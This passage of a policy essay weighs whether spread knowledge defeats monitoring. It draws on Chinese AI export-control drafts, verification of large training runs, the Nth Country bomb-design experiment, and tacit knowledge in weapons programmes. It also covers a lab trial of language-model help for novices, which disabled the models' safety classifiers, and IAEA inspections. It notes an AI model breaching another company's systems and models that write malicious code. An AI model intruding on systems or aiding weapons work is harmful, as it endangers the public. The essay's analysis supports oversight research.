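No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four had passed two trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Models can pass one threshold and not the other because Chinese developers are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of the network for each piece of text, which limits the computing needed as the number of parameters grows. DeepSeek and several others were still below two trillion, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass that size. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters,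 according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The ranking test is vague. It refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any. It counts results for overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, so a cheap, popular model could qualify through usage alone. The controls might also start or stop applying to a developer as rivals release new models.

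How a model leaves China matters as much as its size. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (JT&N, 2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, examines several ways of serving foreign users. Its interpretation matches the Ministry of Commerce's statement, as reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

| How a restricted model would reach foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
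| Hosted service, such as a website or app | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Licence required |
| Weights placed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence required, possibly automatic |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence or similar shortcut |
| Technology already public | Excluded |

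The Chinese draft therefore doesn't try to control what is already public and focuses on new transfers. People outside China could keep using the Qwen or DeepSeek files they have. The American Diffusion Rule also didn't restrict published weights, but it let developers publish new ones without permission. The Chinese draft would require developers to apply for permission first, though officials promise to grant it almost as soon as they apply.

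An automatic licence leaves no time to test a model, so at first the government would mostly just learn what was about to be released. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants it known that it can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. Once companies are used to filing before every large release, officials could replace automatic approval with a real review. The developer would still hold the only copy at that point, so officials would not face the problem of private copies.

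Part of this system is already running. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies before making it, stating the recipient, the end user and the intended use. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that required this, and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by the state-media account 玉渊谭天, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax have since registered and gone on to publish models openly and license them abroad. It gives no details, and a state outlet trying to calm the industry would be unlikely to mention a company that had been refused.

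The draft has more than one purpose. Two entries directly concern hacking, and would ban exports of certain AI systems that write malicious code and require licences for some that find software flaws. But ChinaTalk considers the controls on frontier models mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property. The commerce ministry also plans to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, according to the statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). That rule makes sense for protecting a commercial lead but is odd for safety, because a model that falls from ninth to eleventh place is still just as useful to an attacker.

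Developers could also adapt to the thresholds by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, or by releasing a larger one before the rules are final and then relying on the exclusion for public technology. And if China did hold back its best models, others would try to replace them. Shivam notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral and other companies in March 2026 to build open frontier models. Chinese controls would probably have the most effect in the months before a comparable model appeared elsewhere.

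The licensing rules are still a draft. The ministries took comments until 15 November and appear not to have issued a final version by 1 December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a notice the South Korean law firm Yulchon posted that day, described the final scope as undecided. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, said the practical meaning of the promised shortcut for open releases was unclear. He also thought the new requirements could stop Chinese companies from offering their best models through foreign cloud providers, or delay them.

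If that happened, China would close part of the gap that worries MacCarthy, since its government can reach developers that American law cannot. The two governments would still have to agree on which models were dangerous, and they could not determine that from a leaderboard or parameter counts.

### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose proposal Toner criticises, observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists largely by controlling inputs such as fissile material, and they look for equivalents in AI. Their plan has three parts: compute security, which tracks advanced chips; information security, which protects sensitive research as well as weights; and AI security, which combines guardrails with checks on users.

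Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Tracking them would help monitor the next training run and large-scale use in data centres. Protecting a model's weights helps until the developer publishes them. Neither measure does much about a model that is already on thousands of private computers, and Toner's objection about falling costs is strongest for such models.

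"Superintelligence Strategy" also predicts that states will restrain each other through the threat of sabotage. If one country seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals could sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing the data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat depends on knowing what the other side is training, and a government that guessed wrong could start a war over an ordinary commercial project. Agreed inspections might be a safer source of information than espionage.

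### Checking a large training run

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. If one chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts, whereas Kemp's centrifuge plant could run on a diesel generator. Spreading the run over a year would reduce the number of chips to about 8,000, which would be easier to hide, but inspectors would have four times as long to find them.

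The chips in a data center can serve customers of an existing model or train a new one, so inspectors who find the building still need to determine how the chips are being used. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to do this. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots, repeating parts of it if necessary. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could assemble a large undeclared stock. As in nuclear accounting, inspectors would compare a declaration with physical traces that would be hard to fake.

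*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods that could help rival states trust such checks. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The methods overlap so that a state that doubts a rival's chips, or fears a hidden weakness in its own, can rely more on the others. The system also has to protect trade secrets, because no government would let a competitor's inspectors copy its best model. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the tools have yet to be built or tested under attack.

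Anyone designing such an agreement would also have to choose how large a training run must be before it is inspected. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have missed every Chinese model released by October 2026, even though American government evaluators had judged one of them, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model about six months older. Lowering the limit to 2 × 10²⁵ would cover the largest Chinese runs. On the same assumptions, a 90-day run of that size needs only about 6,400 chips and nine megawatts, so inspectors would have to visit many more sites and would see far more ordinary commercial work.

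## Whether public knowledge amounts to a capability

The argument from diffusion first assumes that the actors of concern already have the capability. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began something close to a test of this premise. It asked two young physicists who knew nothing about weapon design to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. China had not yet tested a bomb, and officials wondered which country would be next, so the laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment.

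### Three physicists and a library

The two recruits, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had just finished their doctorates and worked on the project half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember hearing of implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb.

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces the operating rules. The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask for help with calculations. They had to put every technical question in writing to a committee of laboratory staff, so nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. An imaginary Nth Country Treasury told them they could afford to produce only one kind of bomb material. The physicists chose plutonium and implosion, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and later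 said they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner.

They had a complete first design by December 1965, submitted the final one in September 1966 and finished a draft of their report that December, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the laboratory's own weapons experts gave the design a "hypothetical test" by calculating what the device would do. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, Dobson remembered Frank telling them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

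By the mid-1960s, published science was enough for three capable newcomers to produce a plausible bomb design, which is good evidence for the sceptic. They also knew that a bomb was possible, unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos when they began.

### What the physicists did not have to do

Under one of the rules, the physicists had to assume that any material could be made into any shape. This removed manufacturing and procurement from the experiment, so nobody refined plutonium, cast explosives or assembled anything. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a nuclear secrecy blog, objects to headlines claiming that the physicists had built a bomb, because a paper design is a very small part of building one.

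The laboratory's own cost estimates support this objection. It estimated that a typical reactor and its processing plants would cost $60 million in 1960s prices, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Plutonium production was the largest expense. A country that copied the experiment would have had its design after three person-years of work, but would then have needed several hundred people every year to make the plutonium.

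The committee also helped the physicists by standing in for the test groups that a real country would have had. When the physicists needed the result of an experiment, senior weapons staff answered them, and a real country would have to train such people itself. But the rules also slowed the physicists down. They spent a lot of time wording their requests and interpreting the replies, and they put off some questions because they didn't want to look foolish.

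Two Livermore weapons physicists reviewed the design. Most of their critique is still secret, but in one surviving passage they call confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because the laboratory selected strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Decades later, Selden thought a terrorist group could make a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources", neither of which published information provides.

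### Skill that documents do not carry

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a bomb requires not only plutonium but also tacit design knowledge, which exists only in people. They argued that if all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense become "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them would have to repeat something like the original invention.

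Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the work. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that in 1942 Oppenheimer thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for Los Alamos allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, though the basic idea of the bomb had hardly changed since 1943. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from engineering jobs that the physicists had expected to be simple.

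Countries that copied the bomb had similar trouble. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that Soviet scientists still needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had devastated, so we can't tell how much of the four years was due to missing skill.

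A better comparison would be between groups that both had the material. Livermore's early history provides one. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Dennis describes how the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. Livermore's designers were attempting new kinds of weapon, however, so the failures reflect ambition as well as inexperience. Dennis also cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, which apparently had little effect on how fast Pakistan built its own.

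Dennis concludes from these cases that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. In terms of the timing test for nuclear warnings, the delay gives other governments more time to detect the work and respond.

Any single gap in skill may cause only a short delay. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) describes how Iranian centrifuges kept destroying themselves until engineers realised that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. The mistake probably delayed them by weeks. A programme will run into many problems like this, but Kemp's figure of two years for a simple home-grown centrifuge suggests that competent engineers can solve them fairly quickly.

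Tacit knowledge can also spread, though it usually has to travel with people. After the Cold War the United States paid for civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, fearing that they would sell their skills abroad. Carrigan notes that the feared exodus to rogue states never happened. Successful nuclear programmes almost always rely on their own citizens and send many of the first generation abroad to train. South Africa trained five of its laboratory heads at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while American and Russian officials were mostly watching for scientists leaving Russia. Carrigan wants governments to tell the IAEA who is going where to train, a form of monitoring that makes sense only if written knowledge is not enough.

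MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their thesis by acknowledging that their research does not rule out people building a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts. Their evidence about fading skill therefore applies better to a modern arsenal than to a single bomb, and the argument from diffusion may require only that someone can build one bomb.

### Biological programmes with money and scientists

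Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, disputes the common belief that the knowledge needed to make biological weapons moves easily from one group to another. Her argument challenges the sceptic's case even for weapons that need no equivalent of enriched uranium. Drawing on past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, she argues that analysts should pay more attention to intangible factors, such as how a programme organises its work and whether secrecy stops its scientists from learning from each other. Her later book of the same name concludes that these programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

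The American programme illustrates her point but shows how hard it is to prove. ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3*, a collection of reviews of the book, describes a programme with no unified management, poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority. A government that doesn't much want a weapon may get poor results even if the weapon is not especially hard to make.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents in the 1990s. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the group failed to make a weapon that could cause mass casualties despite its impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation. He infers that mass-casualty bioterrorism is harder than many people had assumed.

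Aum was also badly run. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes short attention spans and a tendency to neglect technical problems in both the cult's biological work and its arms buying. A more patient group might have done better. A barrier to one weapon can also push a group towards an easier one. Aum failed in biology, but it was working on chemical weapons at the same time and came to rely on them instead. In 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent.

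For some weapons, public knowledge is almost enough. In 2011 the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training, used information from the internet to build a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo. He also needed materials, money and time, but he could get all of them alone. The sceptic's premise is therefore much more plausible for a conventional bomb than for a biological weapon, and saying generally that dangerous knowledge "is already out there" obscures this difference.

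### When a machine or a company supplies the skill

All this evidence comes from the past, and the need for skill can shrink. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of the skill into machines, and now a laboratory needs only someone trained to operate one. Contract laboratories can also reduce the need for skill, since a customer can pay one to carry out a step instead of learning it.

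Progress of this kind is the main reason to doubt that the old barriers will last. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's commentary on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, disputes her optimistic view that advances in biotechnology will not greatly erode them. Studies of programmes from the 1940s to the 1990s can't settle the disagreement.

Montgomery gives some reason for caution about how quickly 3D printing will spread weapons. He reports no evidence so far that it has increased the risk of weapons of mass destruction. Many people expected it to spread weapons because anyone can copy the digital files that describe a part, but he finds that the machines still take a lot of skill to use and that suppliers already need a licence to export some of the metal powders.

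A scientist who learns a difficult technique in private leaves little trace, but someone who buys that skill from a contract laboratory has to send it an order, and the laboratory can ask what the work is for. Automation can therefore replace the barrier of tacit knowledge with a control point. The control point disappears if the machine becomes so cheap and common that nobody notices who buys it, as has happened with PCR machines.

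### A laboratory trial with language models

A language model might also supply missing skill by answering a novice's questions as they come up. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and set them five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study used a virus that does not cause disease.

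The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no written protocols and nobody to ask for help. The main measure was how many people completed the three tasks at the core of the sequence.

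| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main result could easily be due to chance. But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate, which is consistent both with models being useless for this purpose and with models more than doubling a novice's chances.

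Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all the tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that a language model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than the original comparison because the researchers had not planned them in advance.

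The participants' experience fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi would predict. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a person's hands are doing. People who used the language models considered them less helpful as the weeks passed. But some of the trouble had little to do with manual skill. In one task the models frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a more accurate model could fix.

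The trial is a poor guide to newer models because its participants used the best ones available in mid-2025, and developers have since released several generations. Hong and colleagues call for more testing in physical laboratories as models and their users improve.

The internet-only group tests the diffusion premise without any AI. Its members had the whole internet, eight weeks and a laboratory that somebody else had paid for, and about 93% of them did not finish. A sceptic can answer that five beginners did, and that an attacker could take longer or try with more people. Public knowledge was enough for those five once they had been given the laboratory and everything else they needed.

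### The order that a company can read

In the trial, participants worked out what materials they needed and asked the researchers for them. Outside a trial, they would have to buy the materials. Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to order, and some of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening still works when the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus is public, because a person who has the sequence still needs to get the DNA.

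A control on materials can become more valuable as information and advice improve, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 novices try to make something dangerous, and 6.6% of them, or 66 people, would succeed if given a laboratory and materials. If only one in twenty can get both, about three succeed. A language model that raised the success rate by a factor of 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, would raise this number to about nine. If controls on materials then weakened so that one in five could get what they needed, about 35 would succeed. These figures are only an illustration, since the trial's volunteers were not attackers.

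Screening DNA orders has serious gaps. Many countries don't legally require companies to screen, so a customer refused by one company may find another that doesn't check. A list of known dangers can miss something new. Some laboratories make DNA on their own machines and don't need to order it. Screening also doesn't stop someone from collecting an organism from nature or stealing it from a laboratory. A government can close some of these gaps by requiring companies to screen orders and machine makers to build in the same checks, but it has no similar way to control a sequence that people have already downloaded.

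### What a weights file carries

Model weights are unlike any of the documents in these cases, because copying them passes on tacit knowledge. Anyone who copies the file has a machine that can recognise a flaw in a program, even though nobody can write down how it does so. This is an exception to MacKenzie and Spinardi's inference, quoted by Carrigan, that people can't effectively store tacit knowledge or pass it on by impersonal means. The Nth Country physicists needed years to turn published papers into a design, while someone who downloads a model can use what it learned the same day.

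Filtering the training data can remove some of the knowledge stored in a model's weights. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, describes an experiment in which filtered models scored close to chance on tests about biological dangers. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so filtering had removed specific facts but not the general ability to work with them.

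Whether this skill amounts to a capability depends on whether a person or the model has to do the remaining work. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, which most of the trial's participants could not finish even with the materials provided. A model that writes software can run its program, read the error message and try again without any physical work. Some cyberattacks then require only a suitable computer, a connection to the target and an unrepaired flaw in the target.

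These inputs still matter. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, for example, got into another company's systems only because of a configuration error. A skilled model may also fail against a well-defended network, or cost too much to run for long. But an attacker may be able to overcome these obstacles without building anything like a plutonium plant or buying anything that a supplier would find suspicious. The sceptic's first premise is therefore close to true for attacks that a downloaded model can already carry out. Against those attacks, the most useful remaining control is repairing the flaw they exploit, which the target's owner can do without knowing who has the model.

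## What monitoring achieved where the know-how already existed

Inspectors have worked in several countries whose engineers had already enriched uranium, separated plutonium or built bombs. No inspector could take that experience away. If monitoring works only by denying people a capability, which is the second premise of the argument from diffusion, those inspections should have achieved nothing.

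### Iraq after the Gulf War

Iraqi engineers gained much of their experience while the IAEA was inspecting the country. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre to check Iraq's declared reactor fuel. Out of their sight, Iraq was building machines for electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to send heavier and lighter uranium atoms along slightly different paths. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War, abandoned the method as too expensive and later published much of the detail. In June 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors with new powers photographed lorries carrying the equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

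That October the UN Security Council approved a plan for long-term monitoring. The IAEA assumed that Iraq would keep its scientists and that they could exploit any nuclear material or suitable equipment that reached them, so the plan concentrated on the material and equipment they lacked. Iraq had to declare precision machine tools and other equipment that could make weapon parts, and inspectors tagged some of it and watched it with cameras. They also sampled river water for traces of nuclear work and could visit any site without notice. By February 1994 the IAEA had also shipped the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium out of the country.

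Even inspectors with these powers missed things. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq, expecting him to talk, handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel the IAEA was inspecting.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air raids, and returned in November 2002. The following March, Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American intelligence agencies had mostly judged that Iraq was rebuilding it, and the United States invaded later that month. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the programme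 in 1991. The group found no concerted effort to restart it and thought the staff's expertise had decayed. Some of the written know-how had survived, as Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge work, had kept designs and parts buried in his garden for twelve years.

Inspection was only one of the pressures on Iraq. Sanctions limited what Saddam could buy, and bombing had wrecked many of his plants. The Survey Group believed he hoped to resume some weapons work, but only after sanctions were lifted. He did not restart the nuclear programme during the almost four years without inspectors, which suggests something besides their presence held him back. But the inspectors had already removed the uranium and destroyed much of the equipment, so he would have had to start from very little.

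The inspectors have a stronger claim to credit for getting the facts right in 2003, when the intelligence agencies got them wrong. They did so even though Iraq had plenty of people who knew how to enrich uranium. Their findings did not prevent the war, because the governments that had decided to invade did not accept them.

### South Africa after dismantlement

South Africa had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them taken apart. The engineers finished in 1991, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July. De Klerk disclosed the bombs only in March 1993, after inspectors had spent more than a year checking South Africa's declared uranium.

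The IAEA then added weapons specialists to its team. Everyone who had built the bombs still knew how, so the inspectors tried to find out whether any bomb material was missing. No outsider had watched the enrichment plant while it was making weapon-grade uranium, so they went through years of its operating records, calculated how much uranium-235 it should have produced, and compared the result with the amount in storage. They also interviewed staff, examined the buildings where the bombs had been made, and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete or that the weapons programme had continued.

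Inspectors cannot use an old enrichment plant's records to account for every kilogram of uranium, for the reasons Fetter gave about estimates of past production. The IAEA's conclusion was credible largely because South Africa answered questions and opened sites it was not obliged to show.

De Klerk had already decided to disarm, so these inspections did not cause the disarmament. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and his government wanted to escape its isolation. Some observers also suspect that it did not want to leave bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. The inspectors gave other countries a reason to believe De Klerk. They did not deny South Africa the material, since it kept its highly enriched uranium, under inspection.

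Uranium accounting did not track how South Africa's engineers later used their skills. In 2004 South African police found part of a centrifuge plant intended for Libya at an engineering works south of Johannesburg. A supplier to A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had ordered it from the works.

### North Korea's false declaration

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors sampled the plant at Yongbyon and found that this could not be true. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separation dates, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium.

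IAEA inspectors exposed a lie by North Korea, which already knew how to separate plutonium, years before its first nuclear test. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts this among the times the agency's safeguards revealed something outside their main purpose of checking declared material. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites that it thought held undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

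The diplomacy that followed led to a 1994 agreement with the United States, under which North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and inspectors sealed and monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods. The freeze lasted eight years and kept the plutonium in those rods out of use. The reactor could make roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a year, so the freeze also prevented the production of perhaps eight bombs' worth.

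The freeze ended after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of a secret effort to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003, and then separated the plutonium in the rods. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the ability to stop North Korea from becoming a nuclear power ended when verification did. The order of events is consistent with this, but also with the opposite explanation, that North Korea expelled the inspectors because it had decided to build bombs. Its enrichment work during the freeze supports the second explanation. In the model of monitoring's yearly benefit, the chance of detection was high and the chance of an effective response was low. Detection still had some value because it made the freeze possible, but it could not make the freeze last.

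Inspectors returned for a time under a later agreement, but since their second expulsion in 2009 the IAEA has relied mainly on satellite pictures, which can show when a building goes up but not how many centrifuges are inside. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that construction of a new extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon began in mid-September and that the exterior was complete by late October.

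### What the 2015 agreement did in Iran

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed when it reached the 2015 deal with six world powers, and its engineers had been enriching uranium for years. The negotiators left that know-how alone and limited what Iran could do with it.

| Limit or inspection | How long it was to last |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years |
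| No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas in stock | 15 years |
| No uranium enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotors and bellows | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

The monitoring provisions have the longest terms in the agreement with Iran. Inspectors could make a secret plant much harder to supply by tracking rotors from the workshop and uranium from the mine. Iran would have had to hide a second source of each, as well as the plant itself. The negotiators evidently expected this tracking to be useful for years after Iran was free to enrich as much as it liked.

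Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The IAEA repeatedly verified that Iran was keeping to the main limits on enrichment, until it began exceeding them in mid-2019. Iran surely complied partly to get sanctions lifted, but other governments would hardly have lifted them without a way to check its compliance. Monitoring made a bargain possible with a country whose engineers could already enrich uranium, which contradicts the second premise.

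The inspectors also found signs of past cheating. Under the Additional Protocol, they took samples at three places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and all three contained particles of processed uranium. Baker notes that foreign governments had supplied at least some of the tips, and that nobody outside Iran can say how long the activity went undetected. The IAEA later linked much of the evidence to a weapons-related programme that had ended in the early 2000s, so in some cases the delay was more than fifteen years. A delay that long would make the findings useless as a warning of a bomb in the making, but they did show that Iran's declarations were incomplete.

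### Whether new know-how made a return pointless

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and reached 60% enrichment that April. When President Biden's officials tried to revive the deal, they faced a version of the argument from diffusion, because Iran's engineers had spent two years running better centrifuges. Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned in September 2021 that returning to the old terms would soon fail to restore the old benefits, partly because of what Iran was learning.

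New know-how weakened the old limits. If one advanced centrifuge does the work of five older ones, a secret plant needs only a fifth as many machines and a much smaller building. Iran could also reinstall advanced machines faster if it left a revived deal.

Even a weaker deal would have been useful. If the restored limits had given a breakout time of six months, half the original figure, inspectors with daily instrument readings could have warned other governments almost six months ahead. Without a deal, those governments had about a week to respond. The revived deal would have gained the extra months mainly by removing uranium and machines, which Iran's engineers could not replace with knowledge alone.

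The loss of monitoring was a more serious problem than the new know-how. Since February 2021, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report. If Iran had returned to the deal in 2022 and declared its centrifuges, inspectors could not have told whether it had stored others elsewhere, because of the gap in their records. A government might reasonably have refused to return to the deal for that reason, and the remedy would have been more inspection.

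The talks failed in 2022 for other reasons, including Iran's demands for a guarantee against another American withdrawal and for an end to the investigation of the undeclared sites. Since then the programme has moved further from the one the negotiators knew. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi said that it had changed too much for the old agreement to serve as the basis for a new one, according to UN News' *2015 nuclear deal ‘no basis’ for any new agreement with Iran* (2026). He still wanted an agreement, but a different one.

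### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over the undeclared sites. On the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on the 13th. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and inspectors have never seen the plant.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also ended inspections that The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes as near-daily. The IAEA pulled its staff out for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement reached in Cairo in September 2025 set out how inspections could restart. By November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, Grossi told the board (IAEA, 2025). The board then passed a resolution demanding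 more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. The second round of attacks, which began on 28 February 2026, stopped inspections again.

What the IAEA has found and what it cannot verify are easily confused, and each side in the dispute has reasons to blur them.

| Subject | What the IAEA has found | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | An estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | How much is left, where it is, and whether Iran has diverted any |
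| Uranium gas at lower enrichment | An estimated 8,599.6 kg on the same date | The same |
| Centrifuges | Nothing recent | How many Iran has, and whether it is making more |
| Bombed nuclear sites | Damage visible from satellites, and no sign by October 2026 of repair or rebuilding | Their condition inside and what material remains there |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Only that Iran declared it | Its exact location and whether it contains nuclear material |
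| Tunnels at Isfahan that held enriched uranium | Regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, seen by satellite and reported to Iran in February 2026 | What is in the tunnels now |
| Undeclared past work | Evidence of nuclear material at several undeclared places | Whether any undeclared material or activity remains |

The middle column comes mostly from the IAEA's June report. The finding about repairs comes from Grossi's briefing to the Security Council, reported in dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). He also told the Council that satellites were no substitute for access. By the time of its November report, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, according to Reuters.

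None of this is a finding that Iran is building a bomb, as the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) stresses in its condensed version of the November report. But that distinction may make little practical difference to a neighbouring government planning its defences.

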